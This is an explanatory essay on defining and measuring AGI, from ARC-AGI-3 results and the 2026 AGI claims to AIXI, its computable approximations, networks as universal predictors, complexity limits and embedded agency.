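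Here the designers supplied a method of learning as well as a memory. Voss's remark about people who prepare a program's data also applies to these designers, since some of the intelligence is theirs. But the method works across many games, so the model and harness together are more general than the model alone. Anyone reporting a score needs to state whether it is for the model alone or for the model with the harness.

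### Playing with fewer moves than people

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing many more moves than people, even in games they could finish. It found instead that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people.

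Astra also developed its own shorthand for recording where objects were in the games, how they affected each other, and which moves to make in which order. In one game, it wrote a plan to extend one mechanism to length 3, retract another to length 2, and then shorten the first to 1. Richens and colleagues proved that certain agents must contain a world model but left open whether they plan with it. Astra's notes are fairly good evidence that it planned with a world model in these games. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, was pleased to see explicit symbolic models of this kind. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he said the key question was how robust the ability is.

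The number of actions covers only part of what Chollet wanted to measure. His definition compares the skill a system gains with both its experience of the new task and its prior knowledge. ARC Prize measures experience by counting actions, and tries to control for prior knowledge by building the games from very basic concepts that people already have. But a player may still know more than the games require. A model that had practised on thousands of similar games might need fewer actions in a new one, and so look like a faster learner.

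Efficiency also depends on which resource is measured. Astra's 99.9% run cost nearly $19,000 for the whole set of games. ARC Prize paid its human players $115 for a 90-minute session, in which they attempted about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed. It estimates that powering a human brain for one session would take about 0.6 cents of electricity. Astra is efficient in moves, which matters if moves are slow or dangerous, but probably not in energy.

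### What smaller systems achieved

ARC Prize also runs competitions in which systems have limited hardware and no internet access. Faisal reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 competition with 91.25% on the hidden puzzles, up from the previous year's winning score of 24.03%. Three other teams passed 85%. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, but nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize, which requires a score of 100% according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*.

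*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a highly ranked entry whose agents run on an open language model with 176 billion parameters. In an unfamiliar game, an agent tries a few moves, records the rules it has confirmed and the hypotheses it has ruled out, and saves any useful scripts. It learns the game entirely through its context (the text the model can currently see) and these files. The model's weights are not trained on the test games. The system scored 75.56% on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard, which Frieder attributes to many complementary choices rather than any one component.

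At the other extreme, a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. It may have started with much less knowledge than the winner, so it could be a more efficient learner in Chollet's sense, but final scores alone are not enough to tell.

### Why a perfect score is not proof of AGI

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that saturating the test would not prove that a system was an AGI, and it maintained this position after Astra's result. The games have a narrow format, with a definite goal and deterministic rules, so the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. A job in a hospital or a company has neither. Doing well in the games is evidence that a system can learn unfamiliar rules quickly, but ARC Prize's definition of AGI requires it to acquire *any* skill a human can.

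ARC Prize's choice of tests is another reason for caution. ARC Prize aims to measure the "residual gap" between AI and AGI, so it looks for tasks that people find manageable and current AI finds hard. These tests are useful for finding weaknesses, but they are a biased sample of tasks. A score below 1% makes a model look further from general ability than it is, and a score of 100% can make it look closer once developers have closed that particular gap. ARC Prize is preparing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, which Faisal says will test whether systems can create new ideas as well as apply known ones.

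### Profiles of human abilities

Another approach is to list the abilities that make up human intelligence and test each one. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of ten areas is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of human test results. The areas include general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, vision and several kinds of memory, and each counts for 10% of the total score.

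GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so its score is not an estimate of what current systems can do. The scores for separate abilities are more informative than the total, because an average can hide a missing ability that many tasks require. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. A system with that one zero and full marks everywhere else would score 90%, although it could never learn a colleague's name and remember it the next day.

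Equal weights are as much a choice as the weights in the Legg-Hutter score. The list can also miss abilities that all people share, as Spearman's g can. A profile is still useful to engineers, who can do more with "cannot store memories" than with a score of 57%.

Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed levels of AGI in 2023. Their scheme classifies a system's breadth as narrow or general and rates its performance from "emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person) to "superhuman" (better than everyone). "Competent" AGI would do at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. But assigning a level requires a representative set of tasks and a sample of skilled people for each task, which the scheme does not supply. DeepMind's later cognitive taxonomy, like the list that Hendrycks and colleagues use, divides general intelligence into separate abilities to test.

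### Is generality relative, or even undecidable?

Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that a system can be an AGI only relative to a family of tasks, a distribution D that determines how often each task comes up, a scoring method, and a budget of time, memory and computing power. His nine conditions require, among other things, that the agent succeed at most tasks drawn from D, learn within a limited number of attempts, benefit from earlier tasks, and tolerate small changes to a task. He then offers proofs that generality is relative, fragile and impossible to certify. The first conclusion is sound, but his proofs of the other two show much less than he claims.

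To prove that generality is relative, Majumdar picks one task the agent does well and one it does badly. The agent passes if the distribution D contains only the first task and fails if D contains only the second. This shows that a success rate depends on the tasks, but a distribution with a single task is what "general" is meant to exclude. Majumdar also never checks conditions such as benefiting from earlier tasks. A more interesting question is whether the verdict changes between two broad distributions that reasonable people might choose. No Free Lunch gives better support for relativity, because it shows that a learner's success depends on how well its bias fits the problems it meets.

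The fragility theorem is supposed to show that an arbitrarily small change in D can stop an agent from being an AGI, but this is true only of an agent that is already at the permitted failure rate. Suppose the definition lets an agent fail at 5% of tasks, and an agent fails at 2%. Moving 1% of the probability to tasks it cannot do raises its failure rate to at most 3%, so it still qualifies. Majumdar's own theorem assumes a change larger than the permitted failure rate, which is 5% in this example.

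There is a similar slip in his theorem that universal robustness is impossible. He argues that the guarantee of robustness fails if some alteration hurts the agent on any tasks. This follows only if the guarantee allows no exceptions. A guarantee that allows exceptions on 5% of tasks still holds if the alteration hurts the agent on 1%.

He also gives a limit on transfer. Suppose an agent trains on n tasks drawn at random from D, and scores run from 0 to 1. The expected gap between its average score on those tasks and its average on new ones is at most

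√(2I / n),

where I is the amount of information the trained agent contains about its training tasks, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). With 10,000 tasks and 50 nats, the gap is at most 0.1. Majumdar concludes that if I is small, good results in training cannot reliably show that the agent will do well on new tasks. The formula implies the opposite: the less an agent has memorised about its training tasks, the better its results there predict its results elsewhere.

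Majumdar's most striking claim is that no program can decide whether an agent is an AGI, so a system could not certify itself or an improved successor. The claim rests on Rice's theorem of 1953, under which no program can determine, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. But the theorem is about programs that may run forever, while Majumdar defines his agents as staying within fixed limits on time and computing power. For example, no program can determine in general whether another program will *ever* print "yes", but anyone can find out whether it does so within a million steps by running it for that long.

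The same is true of an agent with a fixed budget. If there are finitely many tasks and each one ends, a tester could in principle run the agent on all of them. If there are infinitely many and D is computable, she could run it on enough tasks to cover 99.9% of the probability, which would give her the success rate to within a tenth of a percentage point. This might take longer than the age of the universe, but the obstacle would be time, not undecidability. In practice she would test a random sample. With 1,000 tasks, her estimate would usually be within about 3 percentage points of the true rate, which is good enough unless the agent is very close to the threshold.

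Even where Rice's theorem applies, it rules out only a program that classifies every agent correctly. A program could still certify some agents correctly and return no verdict on the rest. A self-improving system could use such a program and build only successors that the program certifies.

Majumdar also calls forecasts of AGI "category errors". Some are vague enough to fit that description, but a forecaster can avoid the problem by naming a test, a score and a budget. The Legg-Hutter score shows that a definition can specify its weighting and still cover every computable environment. Majumdar sensibly advises specifying the tasks and resources before claiming that a system is general.

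### The claims of September 2026

The two best-known claims about GPT-6 Astra came from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA. Brockman said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there," and Huang said that "AGI has arrived." AGI Society, which compared the public evidence on Astra with tests that researchers have proposed, points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. It adds that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted.

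Brockman and Huang are right on the looser definitions. DeepMind's researchers classed ChatGPT as "emerging" AGI in 2023, and Astra is far more capable. There is also a strong case that Astra qualifies if AGI means breadth of learning. It works in mathematics, software, science and office tasks, and it learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most of the people who completed them. However, it retains what it learns in a game only in its notes and stored reasoning. The gap between its two ARC-AGI-3 scores shows how much its performance depends on what the surrounding software preserves.

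The result is different under stricter definitions such as METR's, which requires AI to automate the vast majority of non-physical work. AGI Society lists OpenAI's own figures for Astra, which include 97.6% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath test but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These percentages don't translate directly into a share of the world's work, because test designers often choose difficult tasks, but they make it hard to argue that Astra already meets METR's standard.

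Many other tests remain open. In Alan Turing's imitation game, a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, and AGI Society found evidence on this test only from earlier GPT models. Steve Wozniak's coffee test asks a machine to go into an unfamiliar house and make coffee, and a high score on grid games is no evidence that a robot running Astra could do it. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and would accept success at eight as strong evidence of generality. Marcus pointed to these tasks in his reply to Huang.

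AGI Society also warns against crediting Astra with the achievements of other systems. Within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and OpenAI used Astra to formalise and verify it. The proof is therefore not evidence that Astra could have found it alone. It does count in favour of the claim that AGI has arrived if AGI can be a collection of systems, as in Drexler's picture.

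The obvious standard for Brockman's claim is OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI by economically valuable work. GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks from many occupations, would bear on this directly, but OpenAI reported no GDPval result for Astra, as EconoTimes noted in October 2026.

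## How close can a finite machine come to the ideal?

AIXI has the highest possible Legg-Hutter score, but no computer can run it. Some researchers have simplified AIXI enough for a computer to run. Others train a large network on so many kinds of data that it may learn to predict roughly as Solomonoff induction would. The second approach has made much more progress, but it is hard to say how close it comes to the ideal.

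### Why AIXI cannot run

Predicting the next bit by Solomonoff induction requires knowing what each program will print next. Suppose a program has reproduced all the data so far and has then run for a billion steps without printing anything. It may print a 1 at the next step, or it may run forever without printing again. Turing's theorem rules out any general test for whether such a program will print another bit. Waiting longer gives the answer for some programs, but others will still be running, and a short one among them could change the prediction a lot.

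By Putnam's argument, every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence, and Ebtekar and colleagues point out that another predictor can predict that sequence well while being about equally fast. An engineer could add this second predictor to the mixture, but the same is true of the new mixture, and adding many predictors makes it very slow.

AIXI's planning is computable once the predictions are available, but it takes an extreme amount of computation. If an agent has 4 actions and the environment can respond in 10 ways at each step, there are 40^10 possible futures ten steps ahead, or about 10 million billion.

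### Trying every short program

Hutter's own computable version of AIXI is AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps to choose an action. *Goedel Machines* presents it as an answer to AIXI's need for unlimited computation at every input. According to *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009), AIXItl runs all these programs at each step and follows the one with the highest provable lower bound on its future reward. Without the proof requirement, a worthless program could be selected by outputting an enormous reward estimate.

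There are roughly 2^l such programs, so choosing one action takes about t × 2^l steps, not counting the work of finding proofs. Suppose l is 100, which is about 12 characters of text, and t is 1,000. A computer that performs a billion billion steps per second would need about 40 million years for each action.

Faster computers would help very little, because each extra bit of program length doubles the computation AIXItl needs. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines better chips, more spending and better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. A tenfold increase would allow AIXItl's programs to be 3.3 bits longer. At that rate, going from 100-bit programs to one-kilobyte programs would take about 2,400 years.

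### Penalising slow programs

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior gives less weight to slow programs as well as long ones. A simple version divides a program's usual weight, 2^−length, by its running time, so doubling the running time halves the weight, just as adding one bit does. In the earlier example with ten zeros, the 10-bit program had 64 times the weight of the 16-bit program. If the 10-bit program took 1,000 times as long to run, the 16-bit program would instead have about 16 times the weight of the 10-bit one.

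This change makes the prior computable. If every program is run for a million steps, the programs that have not finished by then have a combined weight of less than one millionth, because their usual weights add up to at most 1 and each is divided by more than a million. The error therefore has a known limit, which shrinks as the programs run for longer. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* describes this as scaling the universal approach down until it becomes computable.

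The learner now also assumes that the world is quick to compute, so it will be slow to recognise a pattern that takes a long computation to produce. Putnam's argument applies to it too, so there will always be some computable sequences it fails to predict. Genewein and colleagues still consider versions of AIXI with a speed prior impractical.

### An approximation that played games

Veness and colleagues built the first approximation of AIXI that ran on an ordinary workstation. Their agent learns by context tree weighting, which averages over a huge number of rules that predict the next bit from the most recent bits, and gives simpler rules more weight. To plan, it samples possible futures instead of checking them all, and takes more samples for actions that look promising.

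The agent started each game without knowing the rules. In one game, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a pot of gold is behind the other. Opening the right door earns 10 points, and opening the wrong one loses 100. The agent can also listen, which loses 1 point and gives the tiger's correct position 85% of the time. Opening a door after one report has an expected result of −6.5 points. Two matching reports raise the probability of being right to 97% and the expected result to about 6.7, so the agent has to learn to listen more than once before opening a door.

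With enough experience and computation, the agent played almost optimally in this test and seven other small ones. A simple maze took 2,500 steps of experience, noughts and crosses against a random opponent took 500,000, and a poker game with three cards took 5 million. Planning mattered most in a harder version of the tiger test, where the agent had to sit down to listen and stand up to open a door. The agent averaged 3.97 points per step, while a simpler planner that carefully compared only its first actions averaged −0.97.

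The largest test was a version of Pac-Man in which the agent could see only what was next to it or in a straight line, and could smell nearby food. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. It did not learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes moved erratically in long, empty corridors.

Veness and colleagues name two main limitations of their agent, the first practical version of AIXI. One is that its prediction rules are too simple for real images or sound. In Pac-Man the rules used only the last 96 bits, and each turn took 26 bits, so the agent could remember fewer than four turns. The other is that the agent plans too few steps ahead to explore as AIXI does. AIXI explores whenever it expects the information to bring more reward than it gives up to get it, but an agent that plans four steps ahead doesn't count reward that arrives on the fifth.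 The researchers therefore had to make the agent explore by acting at random, 99.99% of the time at first and less often later.

*A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022) replaces the most recent bits with logical statements about the history, which could include "a ghost was visible in the last 20 turns". This makes it easier to give the agent background knowledge, but somebody has to supply it.

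### Should the definition include scarcity?

The AI researcher Pei Wang instead defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. When a child runs into the kitchen, for example, the cleaning robot has to brake immediately, whether or not it has considered every hypothesis. By Wang's definition, AIXI is not intelligent, because it never has to choose which hypotheses to leave out.

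Michael Timothy Bennett developed this idea in 2025. He also treats intelligence as adaptation and describes AGI as an "artificial scientist". Real scientists have limited time and money, so they have to choose which few hypotheses to test and which experiments to run. AIXI considers every hypothesis at once and discards one only when the data contradict it.

*Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) gives the AIXI camp's reply by comparing AIXI to minimax, the rule for perfect play in games like chess. No computer can apply minimax to a whole game of chess, but chess programs approximate it, and their designers know what they are approximating. In the same way, AIXI would reduce the conceptual problems of AI to computational ones.

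Wang's starting point looks like the better guide to building systems. Monte Carlo AIXI worked because its designers chose well which rules to consider and how to sample the future, and the AIXI equation does not supply those choices. AIXItl shows that resource limits are hard to add afterwards, because each program it runs is limited but the search for the best one is enormous. Ebtekar and colleagues concede part of this. They write that a learner with unlimited resources can commit to a universal prior at the start, but a limited learner keeps finding new candidate programs, so its bias has to accumulate over time.

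However, Wang's definition does not show how much better a system could have done. The researchers knew their agent was nearly optimal in the tiger test only because they could calculate the optimum. An ideal can be useful as a benchmark even if it is a poor guide to building a system.

The disagreement also matters less if most of the search happens before the agent has to act. A company can spend months training a network that then answers in seconds.

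### Training a network to do the inference

Suppose a factory makes equal numbers of two kinds of coin. One lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. A network trains on millions of records, each a series of tosses of a single coin, and has to predict every toss. Among the records that start with heads, 82% have heads on the second toss (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so the network minimises its log loss there by giving heads a probability of 82%.

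A Bayesian statistician gets the same answer by calculating that the coin is 90% likely to be the kind that favours heads. The network doesn't have to be told about the two kinds of coin or Bayes' rule. After training, it can adjust its predictions to a new coin as the tosses come in, even though its weights no longer change.

More generally, a network with the lowest possible average log loss predicts like the mixture

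ξ(x) = Σ w_ν · ν(x),

where ν stands for each process that generated training data and w_ν for how often that process came up. If the processes are random programs, ξ is Solomonoff's mixture. Training then does the expensive averaging in advance, which researchers call amortised inference.

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict the output of random programs. Each program used a language with seven instructions, ran for up to 1,000 steps, and produced at most 256 symbols. They also trained networks on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, and on simple random processes for which context tree weighting gives the exact Bayesian answer.

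On the simple random processes, the largest transformer (the kind of network behind language models) matched the exact answer. This is good evidence that a network can learn Bayesian inference from prediction alone.

The results on random programs are harder to interpret. Larger networks did better, and all of them beat a benchmark based on the length of the programs that produced the data. But Grau-Moya and colleagues describe the benchmark as loose, and nobody can calculate the true Solomonoff predictions. The networks had clearly learned real patterns, but the experiment could not show how close they were to the ideal.

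Transformers trained only on random programs were also slightly more accurate than chance on the 15 algorithmic tasks. However, transformers failed on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the length they had trained on, while LSTMs, an older kind of network, did better. Solomonoff induction has no maximum length, so the transformers had at best learned to approximate it over a limited range of lengths.

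Random programs almost never print anything people care about. Grau-Moya and colleagues proved that a designer can make interesting programs more likely without losing universality, as long as every program still has some chance of being sampled. This in effect chooses a different universal computer, so the old question of which computer to use becomes one of which data to train on. Human writing is a sensible choice if the network will perform human tasks.

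### The cost of small errors

No real network reaches the lowest possible loss. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculated how much this can matter. Suppose the network's average loss over a whole sequence is at most η bits above the minimum. For a process with weight w in the training mixture, they proved that

total expected squared error ≤ 1.1 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w).

The logarithm grows slowly, but η/w can become very large. If η is 0.01, the bound is about 22 when the process generates one training sequence in a thousand, and about 11 million when it generates one in a billion.

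Errors of this size are possible. Suppose an opening appears in one training sequence in a million. Replacing the network's next 10,000 predictions with 50% guesses would raise the average loss by at most 0.01 bits, which would be easy to miss. But if a process always starts with that opening, the network would be useless for the next 10,000 steps.

The extra error, averaged over the training mixture, is only of order η. Li and Teng also cover tests with a different mixture. If no process is more than C times as common in the test as in training, the bound is roughly proportional to Cη. This could help explain why models score well on benchmarks and still fail at rare tasks.

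One suggested remedy is to train on extra examples of rare but important tasks. That should help, but someone has to know which rare tasks will be important, and a general learner is supposed to handle tasks nobody listed. However, the theorem concerns the worst network with a given loss, and a real network may do better on rare tasks because they share structure with common ones.

### Do networks already favour simple programs?

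Training data alone cannot explain why networks generalise. By the No Free Lunch theorem, a network that fits all its training sequences could still give any output on new ones, even if random programs produced the data. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore look for a bias in the networks themselves.

Some of the evidence concerns wide networks, which have many units in each layer. If you try random weights until such a network fits the data, a disproportionate share of the solutions compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute. Small networks can encode small circuits, so this resembles a preference for short programs, although it is not the same. Another result relates the size of a network's weights, under certain assumptions, to the size of the smallest circuit that computes the same function.

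*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) makes a stronger connection by proving that minimising the training loss plus a suitable penalty on large weights gives asymptotically optimal compression as tasks become more complex. But this holds for the best possible weights, and real training cannot always find them, because a method that did would in effect compute Kolmogorov complexity, which is impossible.

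Ebtekar and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. It makes a bias towards simplicity plausible, but it does not show that the bias extends to all short programs or that practical training methods preserve it.

### Replacing planning with prediction

An agent with a good predictor still has to choose actions. AIXI chooses them by searching through possible futures, while two newer designs rely mostly on the predictor.

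Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI in 2023. It learns to predict its own behaviour as well as the environment. For each available action, it predicts the total reward from taking that action now and then behaving as it expects to. It chooses the action with the highest predicted reward. With four actions, it compares four predictions, while a search 20 steps ahead would face about a trillion action sequences. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that people plan in a similar way, since we make plans without knowing which strategy we will eventually follow.

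*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that Self-AIXI's convergence to AIXI depends on its hypotheses including the correct description of its own policy. This is difficult to arrange because the policy depends on the hypotheses, so adding a description of the agent changes the agent and may make the description wrong. Theorists can avoid this with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. The original proof also needed strong extra assumptions. Kim and Lee removed them and proved that Self-AIXI eventually comes within a chosen margin of optimal behaviour.

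Their own agent, AIQI, directly predicts its total reward over the coming steps, so it can't check a prediction until those steps have passed. If the total covers ten steps, AIQI can use ten predictors in rotation. Each one makes a prediction every tenth step, by which time the result of its previous prediction is available.

Genewein and colleagues combine these results with the work on amortised inference. A large network trained on broad data might approximate a universal predictor, which needs relatively little more to become a universal agent. This gives some theoretical support for how companies now build AI. But the guarantees for Self-AIXI and AIQI concern the long run, and how closely today's agents follow either design is an open question.

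### What to compare a language model with

AIXI is a learning method, while a trained language model is what another learning method produced from a vast amount of text. The model can therefore translate French immediately, which AIXI with an empty history could not do, but this does not make the model the better learner. For this reason, Genewein and colleagues compare AIXI with a network's architecture and training algorithm together. To judge a trained model, they would first give AIXI the same training data.

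Even then, the model could outperform AIXI on a benchmark that happened to suit its training method. AIXI's advantage appears as the range of tasks broadens, because it is optimal on average over all computable environments.

AIXI learns from every observation for as long as it runs, whereas a language model's weights usually stay fixed after training, so it has to keep anything new in its context or in notes. Genewein and colleagues list continual learning, very long contexts and robust planning as remaining weaknesses of current models. Better memory would help with at least the first two, and memory's large effect on ARC-AGI-3 scores suggests that it matters a great deal.

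They also discuss a possible "abstraction barrier", the hypothesis that systems trained on human writing can recombine human concepts but cannot discover fundamentally new ones. They think a current model trained on just as much text, but with only science from before Newton, would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. This may be true, but AIXI might also fail if the text lacked the necessary measurements, and the remedy would then be experiments rather than a better learning method. Giving both learners the same data helps to distinguish a limit of the learning method from a lack of data.

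Genewein and colleagues conclude that current methods might get well beyond human level without meeting a fundamental theoretical obstacle, but call the arguments incomplete and inconclusive. They acknowledge that universal AI theory did not drive most recent progress. The theory therefore offers an explanation of why existing methods might work, which is weaker support than if engineers had used it to find those methods.

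### Which hardness limits are real?

Some problems may take too long even for an agent that learns perfectly. In 3-SAT, the agent is given a list of conditions on n yes-or-no variables and must decide whether some combination of answers satisfies them all. Each condition offers up to three alternatives, such as "the lamp is on, or the door is shut, or the robot is charging". Trying every combination takes 2^n attempts.

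A method is polynomial if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. A polynomial method for 3-SAT would yield one for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, which would mean P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it.

If they are right, no machine can solve every large 3-SAT problem in polynomial time, however intelligent it is. But this limit concerns the worst case. A program might still solve nearly all the problems people actually have, or find solutions that are close to the best. Delivery companies plan good routes every day, although finding the shortest route is a hard problem. So worst-case hardness does not show that an AI can't design a drug or schedule a factory. Cryptography needs a stronger assumption, that typical cases are hard, because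 a code that could usually be broken would be useless.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger claim than P ≠ NP, held that any method for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted it by finding a method whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) reports that the result came with a Lean-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), based on an algorithm that an internal Claude model found. Genewein and colleagues imagine a future in which almost anyone could afford AI runs of this kind.

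If the exponent were n / log₂ n, the method would take about 2^100 steps for 1,000 variables, compared with 2^1,000 for trying every combination. That is still far too slow. A polynomial method that took n³ steps would need only a billion. P versus NP therefore remains open. Researchers had also used the Exponential Time Hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard. Those arguments no longer hold, though the problems may still be hard for other reasons.

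P versus NP matters for approximating Solomonoff induction too. Suppose a learner wants a program of at most l bits that reproduces its data within t steps. The learner can check a proposed program by running it for t steps. If P equalled NP and the algorithm for solving such search problems were fast in practice, the learner could find a program without trying all 2^l candidates.

The October algorithms do not make this search fast. The usual translation of the search into 3-SAT needs at least one variable for each step the program runs. For a 100-bit program that runs for a million steps, that is more than a million variables, and the new kind of method could take longer than trying all 2^100 programs. The limits that Turing and Putnam proved would apply even to a fast search, because it would find only programs that finish within the chosen time.

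## What fails when the agent is part of the world it reasons about?

AIXI is a poor model of a real machine partly because real machines have limited computing power, and partly because the calculation that chooses AIXI's actions happens outside the world it acts on. In Hutter's formula, the agent and the world exchange only actions, observations and rewards, much as a person playing a video game only watches the screen and presses buttons.

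The cleaning robot's computer, by contrast, is in the flat. An agent that is physically part of the world it reasons about is called an embedded agent. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the problems this creates. An agent with unlimited computation could solve some of them, but others would remain.

### What the separation hides

The robot might drive into a full bath, and AIXI can consider a world in which its actions then stop having any effect and the rewards stop. But the formula assumes that AIXI will choose the best action at every later step, so it cannot properly represent a virus that rewrites the planning code or an engineer who updates it. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that real agents depend on their environment for resources, and that the environment can spy on and manipulate them.

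The environment may also contain copies of the agent. If two identical robots meet in a doorway, each robot's decision to wait is in effect the other's decision too. A burglar with a copy of a robot's code could predict where the robot will be at midnight.

Finally, the robot is smaller than its world. A complete model of the flat would have to include the robot's computer, and therefore the model itself. AIXI avoids this problem by being bigger than any world it considers, but a real agent has to leave things out, so the true world is usually not among its hypotheses. Solomonoff induction keeps a partial guarantee in this case, because its loss stays within a fixed amount of any computable predictor's, but the known guarantees about AIXI's actions no longer hold. Demski and Garrabrant note that without the true world among its hypotheses, a Bayesian agent's probabilities can oscillate forever,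 and it may never identify what causes what.

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went furthest in removing the separation between agent and environment. In their most extreme model, from 2012, the agent is some of the bits on the tape of a machine that computes the universe. Demski and Garrabrant object that this defines intelligence from the viewpoint of a superintelligent designer who chooses which agent to put into the world, and that no embedded agent can take that viewpoint.

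### An agent that predicts its own actions

Researchers have often assumed, usually without proof, that AIXI would fail if it treated itself as part of the world. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) examines the most direct way to make AIXI treat itself this way. The resulting agent, joint AIXI, applies Solomonoff induction to the whole history of actions, observations and rewards, so each hypothesis has to explain the agent's own actions as well as the observations and rewards it receives.

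This means the agent's own choice of action can change its beliefs about the world, which could not happen in AIXI. Suppose two programs have predicted everything equally well so far and have equal weight, but one gives the robot's next action a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1. Once the robot takes that action, the first program has nine times the weight of the second.

But joint AIXI's choices are harder to compute than anything its hypotheses can produce, so none of them describes the agent correctly. Wyeth and Hutter therefore considered the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions. Their test world has two buttons, 0 and 1, and the reward is always the number on the button pressed. They proved that some sequence of presses prevents joint AIXI from learning even this rule. The probability it gives to the correct reward keeps falling short of 1 by at least a fixed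 margin. AIXI's usual mixture learns the rule whatever the sequence.

They also found a small repair. If joint AIXI rescales Solomonoff's probabilities to add up to 1, it learns to predict any deterministic environment, whoever chooses the actions. So in the two-button world, the missing probability went to programs that print nothing more, not to programs that predict the wrong reward, which makes the failure milder than it first appears.

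Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether joint AIXI would ever choose a harmful sequence of actions. If it never does, the failure they proved would not occur in practice. They also don't know whether rescaling is enough in environments with chance events, though they think it probably isn't. Their theorems are about prediction, so they do not cover damage or changes to the agent's code. Joint AIXI is incomputable, so even the positive result is about an agent with unlimited computation.

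### Two agents of the same kind

Ordinary AIXI has a similar problem when the world contains a second AIXI. It considers only worlds that a program can simulate, and no program can simulate AIXI. Each agent therefore gives no weight to the truth about the other, and the theorem that its predictions will become accurate does not apply.

In 1993, the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer described the missing condition, which is that each player's beliefs contain a grain of truth. This means the beliefs give positive probability to what the other players will actually do. If players with such beliefs know the rules of a repeated game and always choose the best action given their beliefs, they end up close to a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own policy.

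The condition is hard to meet because the players' beliefs must cover policies that are best responses to such beliefs. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose the game is repeated, and each player expects the other to cooperate until some unknown step, or until someone defects, and to defect forever after that. The best response is another policy of the same type, so the beliefs contain a grain of truth. But if the players also consider tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may no longer be among the policies they consider. Adding it changes their beliefs, which changes the best response again, and so on.

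Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, avoided this circularity with a reflective oracle, the hypothetical device also used for Self-AIXI. A user gives the oracle a program and a number p, and asks whether the program outputs 1 with a probability above p. If the program always outputs something, the oracle has to answer correctly unless the probability is exactly p, in which case it may answer at random.

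This freedom prevents a paradox. A program could ask the oracle whether its own output is more likely than not to be 1, and then do the opposite. If the oracle always answers yes, the program outputs 0, and if it always answers no, the program outputs 1, so both answers are wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.5, and either answer is allowed.

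An agent can use the oracle to choose between actions A and B. It writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

(V(A) − V(B) + 1) / 2,

where V is the expected future reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and asks whether this is above 0.5. If A is worth 0.7 and B is worth 0.5, the probability is 0.6 and the agent takes A. If they are worth the same, the probability is 0.5 and the oracle may choose at random. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, this is how two agents can predict each other without contradiction. Each finds both sides of the coin equally good, and the oracle makes each of them play heads half the time.

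The programs that can consult the oracle include every computable policy and the best responses to beliefs over all these programs, so the beliefs contain a grain of truth. Nobody can build the oracle, but Leike and colleagues proved that a program can approximate one. The program's answers converge on the oracle's, though nobody can tell how close they are at any given time. Wyeth and Hutter point out that this makes the version of AIXI with an oracle easier to approximate than the original. They call this version's unlimited use of computation a serious limitation, because it leaves unclear how such an agent would handle improving itself.

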